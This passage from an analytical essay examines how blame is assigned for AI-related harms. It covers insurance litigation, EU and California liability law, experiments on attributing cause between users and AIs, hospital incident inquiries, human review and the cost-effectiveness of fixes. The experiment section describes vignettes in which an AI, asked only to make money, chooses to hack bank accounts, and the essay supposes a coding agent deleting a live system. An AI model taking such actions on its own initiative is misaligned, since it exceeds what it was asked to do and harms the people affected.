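Whether this defence works depends on what the reviewers would have decided without the prediction. If they would have stopped paying on the same day, the tool made no difference. If they usually followed the prediction, the tool is still a cause even though they signed the decisions, because an insurer that gives its staff a prediction can foresee that they will use it. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. If that is right, reviewers had little room to disagree. The insurer's records could show how often they did, but running the tool on some cases without showing reviewers its predictions would give better evidence.

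The families also allege that the tool had an error rate of 90% and that fewer than 1% of patients appealed. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. If there were 10,000 denials, 100 appeals and 90 reversals, we would know that 90 denials were wrong, or 0.9% of the total, but not how many of the 9,900 unappealed denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be much lower than 90%. It could also be far above 0.9%, since old and ill patients may not appeal even when the denial was wrong.

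In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. UnitedHealth's documents had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The insurer's defence is that people did make them, and whether they did is close to the question the court has to answer. The case was still going on in April 2026.

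### Changing who has to prove what

A family or patient with a good case may still be unable to prove how a model works. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, addresses this by letting courts presume part of the claim. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The claimant must still prove the damage, and normally the defect and the causal link too, but the following presumptions can help.

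| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect | The defect caused the injury |
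| Technical complexity or a similar obstacle makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is likely, or both |

The company can rebut any of these. The woman at the clinic was admitted to hospital late, which is what we would expect from a model that scores breathless patients too low. Once she had proved the defect, the vendor would have to show that the gap in her record would have delayed her anyway. The burden of proof was hers when she lost with a 30% chance. Good evidence about the nurse might still win the case for the vendor.

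Suicide after months of conversation is harder to fit into the table, because it has many causes and a court may not consider it typical of any one defect. The family might have to use the last row and show that a causal link was at least likely. The directive covers death, physical harm and medically recognised psychological injury, but not purely financial losses, so it would not have helped people like Tom, whom Robodebt billed for money he didn't owe.

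California has made a narrower change. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without such a rule, a company might argue that its agent's independent choice broke the chain of causation, as another person's choice can. The law creates no presumption in the claimant's favour. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another person, so the law wouldn't bar OpenAI's argument about Adam Raine's earlier risk. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the state argues that the July attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them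 in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

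## How blame steers the choice of safety fixes

Most harms that involve an AI system never reach a court. The organisation involved still has to decide what to change, often before anyone has worked out the cause, and it tends to change whatever it has blamed. Hospital managers, for example, arrange training if they blame a careless nurse, and patch the model or switch it off if they blame the model. If they are wrong about the cause, the real fault remains while everyone believes it has been fixed.

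### How people pick a cause

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments on how people choose among several causes. Participants in Britain and the United States read a short story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on how much each caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen the result. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution, a graded version of the but-for test.

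In the first experiment, the user only asks the AI to make money, and the AI decides to do it by hacking. On average, the 50 participants gave the AI a causal rating of 80 and the user a rating of 42. The next two experiments changed who decided what, and then swapped the roles.

| What happens in the story | Causal rating of the person | Causal rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to hack the accounts | 82 | 62 |
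| The person asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells the person to hack the accounts | 84 | 56 |
| The AI asks for money and the person chooses to hack | 93 | 27 |

When a person and an AI are involved and one tells the other to hack the accounts, participants rate the person higher as a cause, whichever gives the order. They can't have been applying the but-for test, because in the first of these stories they thought the loss about equally unlikely without the AI and without the user, yet they rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy explains this. A person can refuse an order, whereas an AI that follows one looks more like a tool.

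The last two experiments added new parties to the scenario. In the first, a developer who had skipped the safety tests or ignored their results received high causal ratings, which lowered the user's rating but hardly affected the AI's. In the second, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chooses to hack, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing as before and nobody had told participants to divide up a fixed total. An investigator who draws the software as six boxes and the user as one may likewise lead readers to see the user as less of a cause.

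In these stories it is clear who did what, which is seldom true of real incidents. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in which it was unclear who was at fault. A two-member team at a bank makes a bad lending decision, such as turning down qualified applicants from a protected group, and the story doesn't indicate which member went wrong. Participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. They did so even when asked to imagine being that employee, although people usually prefer to blame somebody else. Here too, the best-supported explanation was that the AI seemed less autonomous than a human teammate. The researchers didn't register their predictions in advance, but the effect appeared in all four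 experiments.

So people don't consistently blame or excuse the AI. Earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado review are just as mixed. In some, people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, while a study of healthcare found little difference. People seem to look for whoever was free to choose otherwise. That is a reasonable way to assign blame but a poor way to choose a repair, because the easiest thing to change may be a database or a form, which can't make choices.

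### The person nearest the accident

Hindsight bias also distorts the search for causes. Once we know an outcome, we tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those people rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

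Suppose an engineer approves 400 requests from a coding agent in a month, and the 401st deletes a live system. An investigator who starts from the deletion sees a warning that the engineer ignored, but to the engineer the request looked much like the 400 before it. The investigator can test the finding of carelessness by mixing that request with 50 harmless ones, hiding the outcomes, and asking other engineers which they would have stopped. If most of them would have let it through, the finding is doubtful.

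People judging an event in hindsight are hardest on whoever was closest to it. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

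After the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and decided that the company was not criminally liable. The driver had been looking at a phone, so the charge had a basis. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for rare events soon start to miss them. Replacing the driver with a more conscientious one would not have fixed that problem.

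Repeated failures can shift blame from the driver back to the company. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, and one large group of them included 41 Tesla crashes. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked emergency vehicle for what was reportedly the third time, journalists criticized the company for selling a system that it admitted was unfinished. One crash may be due to a careless driver, but three similar crashes suggest a shared cause, such as Autopilot itself.

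### Is blaming the AI scapegoating?

Many scholars worry about the opposite error. They think people who blame an algorithm are scapegoating it, moving blame onto a target that can't answer back while the executives and engineers who made the decisions escape scrutiny. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, but they argue that the public's urge to blame it is useful evidence about what went wrong, and that institutions should read it like a stream of data from a machine. They sort the public's complaints into three types.

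| Type of blame | A typical complaint | What it suggests | The matching response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Nobody can explain how the system decided | The system is too opaque | Make the system and its results easier to understand |
| Diminished control | There was no way to overrule it | The software has taken over too much authority | Give people back the power to intervene |
| Condemnation | This should never have been allowed | Somebody crossed a moral or safety line | Revisit the rules for using the system, as well as the software |

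Their article is an opinion piece with no new data, so its argument needs testing against cases. The argument is strongest when the complaint comes from someone with first-hand knowledge. For example, if an insurer's reviewers say they couldn't depart from a predicted length of stay, investigators can look up the rule they describe.

Complaints from further away are a less reliable guide to causes. In England in 2020, the public condemned an algorithm for lowering grades, when most of the reduction followed from a policy of matching earlier years. People were right that something had gone wrong, but they blamed the wrong thing. The type of complaint can mislead too. A pupil who didn't understand why the formula had failed her was expressing ignorance, in Killoran and Park's sense, but a perfect explanation would not have changed her grade. Carro and Lagnado's results raise a further problem,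 because if splitting the software into two components halves the user's rating, public blame depends partly on how reporters happened to describe the system.

A lack of public response is even harder to interpret. Richards and colleagues found 21 reports tagged as responses to one incident at a New Jersey high school, where pupils had circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. They found hardly any tagged responses to harms by governments, although those harms included wrongful arrests. An institution that investigated only after public blame would have looked into the school incident and missed the arrests.

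Public blame therefore seems a fair reason to open an inquiry, but it is weak evidence for choosing a remedy. Researchers could test whether it deserves more weight by using incidents whose causes an independent inquiry has already established. People who haven't read the findings would sort the early complaints into the three types, and the researchers would check whether the types predict the causes better than chance.

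### From the finding to the fix

Professional investigators have methods that should protect them from these habits, but the methods also have blind spots. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, compared eight manuals for accident investigators. Every manual relies on some model of how accidents happen, and all eight treated an accident as a complicated chain of events. Investigators look for the factors in their model and then identify those factors as the causes. Each cause becomes a specific problem for somebody to fix.

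Investigations that use different methods can still find the same kinds of causes. In 2010 a heart patient died in a Swedish hospital after staff moved the patient to another intensive care unit because beds were running short. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017), in *One event, three investigations*, compared the three official inquiries into the death. The hospital took four months and wrote 14 pages. The health regulator took 24 months, and the national accident investigation authority took 33 months and wrote 81 pages. All three attributed the death to departures from normal practice close to the patient and shortly before the event. This is only one death, but it suggests that extra time and independence don't widen an inquiry if all the investigators share the same idea of what counts as a cause.

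Finding a cause doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from several industries. Many inquiries stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which somebody could immediately suggest a practical remedy, so what counted as a cause depended partly on which remedies were available. This had less to do with muddled thinking than with organisational constraints of the kind that investigators look for when they study accidents.

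#### What hospital inquiries recommend

The best evidence on how blame affects the choice of safety fixes comes from hospitals. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, analysed 300 Australian investigations of the most serious incidents from 2022 and 2023. They graded the recommendations on a US Department of Veterans Affairs scale, where a measure is strong if it works without anyone having to remember or try harder.

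| Strength | Example | Share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Change the electronic record so that only doctors above a certain rank can alter the criteria for an emergency call | 6% |
| Medium | Review how the hospital runs its safety meetings | 51% |
| Weak | Share the lessons with the department | 43% |

Training and education alone made up 16%. Of the contributing factors, 47% concerned people, such as staff decisions or communication within a team, and 19% concerned the organisation. In 32 of the 300 inquiries, investigators named people as the only cause. In nearly all the reports, investigators stated that they had used a systems approach. They listed about three contributing factors per report, compared with 15 or 16 in recent research where human factors specialists analysed aviation incidents.

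Bowditch and colleagues conclude that blaming individuals leads to weak recommendations. Their plausible explanation is that investigators compare what a nurse did with the written procedure, find a gap, and recommend a better procedure or more training. Investigators seldom watch how staff do the job on an ordinary day, when everybody may be skipping the same step for lack of time. But Bowditch and colleagues didn't check whether the inquiries that blamed people were the ones that made weak recommendations. The grades given to the recommendations reflect how well such measures ought to work, and nobody measured whether patients became safer.

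A smaller study casts some doubt on the mechanism. An English mental health trust replaced root-cause analysis with a systems-based method, and *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports of each kind. The newer reports involved families more and covered the organisation in more depth, but 89% of their recommendations were administrative measures such as new policies, reminders and training, compared with 82% under the old method. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the two sets of reports dealt with different kinds of incident. Still, a better account of the causes did not produce stronger fixes. The researchers point out that strong fixes are hard to design in mental healthcare, where the hazard is rarely equipment that can be redesigned.

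The tool they used to grade the reports also gives credit for avoiding counterfactual reasoning, even though establishing a cause requires asking what would have happened otherwise. In practice, the counterfactuals in such reports may often be of the form "if the nurse had checked the chart", which is just hindsight. "If the software had refused a blank field" is equally counterfactual but leads to a much stronger fix.

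Part of the trouble may be that nobody teaches investigators how to get from a cause to a remedy. Inquiries have elaborate diagrams for working backwards from the harm, but they seem to have no similar tool for working out what to recommend. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (2023) reviewed 11 studies of hospital inquiries, ten of which supplied a total of 4,579 recommendations. None of the studies reported a specific tool for producing recommendations.

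Weak measures are cheap, and a hospital can start them immediately. The people who write the report can also put them in place themselves, whereas a new records system needs a budget from someone else. Training is the most popular weak measure, and *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) suggests that investigators should explain why the previous training didn't work before they recommend more. Teaching the rule again won't help if the nurse already knew it.

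### What organisations do after AI incidents

AI has no comparable collection of inquiries. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent", and companies publish few of their own investigations, so researchers have to work from what organisations do in public.

Richards and colleagues looked for official responses in the AI Incident Database. Its editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses, but only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, and a security company published a "field incident report" after its robot ran into a toddler. Such statements promised improvement but disclosed almost nothing about what the company had learned or would do differently.

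Other companies responded only when a journalist or regulator asked, and they often blamed someone else. When reporters asked about a sepsis model's high error rates, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor it to their own practice. That may be true, but it shifts responsibility for the errors from the developer to the hospitals using the model, and it changes the fix from a better model to better settings at each hospital.

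Companies' responses also seemed to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft opened an inquiry within a month when an incident harmed another organisation, but it responded to the users who encountered Tay with a blog post. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence. Companies may also fix problems without announcing it, so the lack of a statement doesn't prove that nobody acted.

In *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, found that 6,893 of them mentioned some action in response, and sorted these actions into categories. They started with categories such as oversight, testing and documentation, which other researchers had compiled from published safety frameworks. About 40% of the labels they assigned described actions that didn't fit any of these, so they added four categories: restricting or correcting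 the system, legal enforcement, financial measures, and "avoidance and denial".

Denial was common enough to need its own heading. But the figures count articles, so a famous incident weighs more than an obscure one. The labels record what people did but not whether it helped, so the paper leaves open what works, despite its title.

### Adding a human reviewer

After an automated decision goes wrong, the most familiar remedy is to have a person check later ones. Amazon did this after its outage, as did Michigan after its false fraud findings. Human review appeals even to people who disagree about the cause, because a reviewer could in principle catch an error whether it came from the model, the records or the rules.

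A person who checks an AI's work may not correct its errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. Some of the experts thought a person had set the score and others thought an AI had. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they believed it came from an AI. They had the work in front of them and the skill to mark it, so a lack of information can't be the reason. *Bias in the Loop* describes a similar problem outside education. In its experiment, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports, and the paper warns that this kind of review can trigger biases that make performance worse.

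A reviewer also makes mistakes of her own. Let e be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, s the share of those that she corrects, and f the share of right decisions that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after her review is

$$e(1-s) + (1-e)f$$

A human reviewer lowers the AI's error rate only if she corrects more errors than she adds. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 of the 100, but she also overturns 5% of the 900 right ones, which is 45. There are now 105 wrong decisions instead of 100. At an error rate of 10%, she has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one to reduce the number of errors, and that ratio rises as the AI improves. She may still be worth having if the errors she catches are much more serious than the ones she adds.

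A reviewer's chance of catching an error also depends on what she can see. If she reads the same faulty record as the model, she will usually agree with the model. Review is therefore weakest against inherited harm, and phoning the claimant helps more than rereading the file.

A reviewer can change who gets the blame even if she catches nothing. Once she has signed the decision, she can be blamed for the system's failures, and experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that others will hold her more responsible because her co-worker is an AI. Kroll and colleagues similarly complain that many AI safety methods push responsibility down to front-line developers and users. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the possibility that oversight mainly serves to persuade people to trust the system.

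Human review can still be useful, and Goulas and colleagues' method suggests a way to test whether it works in a particular office. The deployer can slip test cases with known errors into the reviewer's queue and count how many she corrects, along with how many sound decisions she overturns. If she corrects few, she may need more time, better information or permission to disagree. An organisation that adds a reviewer without measuring how many errors she catches doesn't know how much the fix helps.

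### How much each fix would prevent

The preventable share can help in choosing among fixes without first settling whom to blame. Suppose a hospital group finds 100 harmful delays among patients scored by its triage model. Bad records alone caused 50, and any model would have gone wrong with them. The model alone caused 20, and both faults together caused the other 30. In one of those 30, for example, the record omitted a heart condition, and the model gave too little weight to the breathlessness that the record did mention. Correcting either fault would have prevented the harm.

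Fixing the records prevents 50 + 30 = 80 delays, and fixing the model prevents 20 + 30 = 50. The preventable shares are therefore 80% and 50%. They add up to 130% because either fix would prevent the 30 delays that needed both faults, so those delays count twice. To make the shares add up to 100%, a report's writer has to divide those 30 delays between the two faults. The records then get anything from 50% to 80% of the blame, and the model from 20% to 50%, depending on how the writer divides them.

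The total can also fall below 100%. If either fault alone would have caused those 30 delays, as with the two programs that flagged Ana, fixing only the records would prevent 50 delays and fixing only the model would prevent 20. The hospital group would have to fix both to prevent the other 30.

In the original version, suppose the records cost £8 million to fix and the model £2 million.

| Fix | Delays prevented | Cost | Delays prevented per £1 million |
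|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 50 | £2 million | 25 |
| Records only | 80 | £8 million | 10 |
| Both | 100 | £10 million | 10 |

Fixing the model prevents more delays per pound, but fixing the records prevents more in total. A manager with £2 million should fix the model, even though bad records contributed to more of the delays. Anyone who thinks the fix should target whatever is most to blame would find this choice perverse.

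The order of the fixes also matters, because once the hospital group has fixed the model, fixing the records prevents only the remaining 50 delays, at £160,000 each. The group should do both if preventing a delay is worth more than £160,000, and fix only the model if it is worth between £40,000 and £160,000. Fixing the records alone is the best choice only if the budget covers £8 million but not £10 million, or if the vendor refuses to change the model.

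Cheaper measures can be compared in the same way. If retraining the clerks costs £500,000 and gets a quarter of the faulty records corrected, it prevents about 20 delays, or 40 per £1 million. That is more per pound than any measure in the table, which helps explain why hospitals like training so much. But 80 patients still face the same delay as before. A weak measure can be a sensible first purchase, but it does harm when the group then stops looking for further fixes.

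A reviewer who reads the same records as the model can't prevent the 50 delays that bad records alone caused. If she catches 40% of the other 50, she prevents 20. A better model would also have prevented those 20, so hiring her after fixing the model would add nothing in this example.

Real investigators won't know the figures of 50, 20 and 30, but they can estimate them by counterfactual replay on a sample of the delays, first with corrected records, then with a better model, and then with both. The estimates will be rough, and no fix works perfectly, but knowing roughly what each fix would prevent is more useful to a manager than a precise verdict on who was at fault.

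### Blaming the AI wrongly and excusing it wrongly

An investigator can wrongly blame an AI system or wrongly excuse it. If the hospital group wrongly blames the model for every delay, it fixes the model and leaves the 50 delays caused by bad records. If it wrongly excuses the model, it fixes the records and leaves the 20 delays the model causes. On these numbers, wrongly blaming the model is worse for patients. The harm can be greater still if the group withdraws the model and returns to a process with more errors or bias, as Amsterdam may have done.

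The balance can change when we look beyond one organisation. Bad records mostly affect the hospitals that keep them, but a vendor sells the same model to many customers. If ten similar hospital groups use the same model, the fault that causes 20 delays here causes about 200 in all, and an inquiry that excuses the model gives the other nine no warning. Excusing the model also tends to leave a person with the blame. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that a focus on individual responsibility hides failures in the wider system. That fairly describes inquiries that end at "user error", though ending at "AI error" can hide just as much about the managers who bought the software.

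A decision about safety also doesn't have to wait until the cause is certain. Suppose a hospital is considering whether to switch off its model for a month while it investigates. If the model is sound, going without it will cause 10 extra delays, because the nurses are slower. If the model is faulty, leaving it on will cause 40. When p is the probability that the model is at fault, switching it off is the better choice if

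$$40p > 10(1-p), \quad \text{that is, if } p > 20\%$$

The hospital should therefore suspend the model even if it is probably not at fault. If leaving a faulty model on would cause only five delays, the threshold for suspending it would rise to 67%. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be and how easily the hospital could reverse it. A month without the model is easy to reverse, but a 20% suspicion would be very poor grounds for dismissing a nurse or telling the public that the vendor had injured the hospital's patients.
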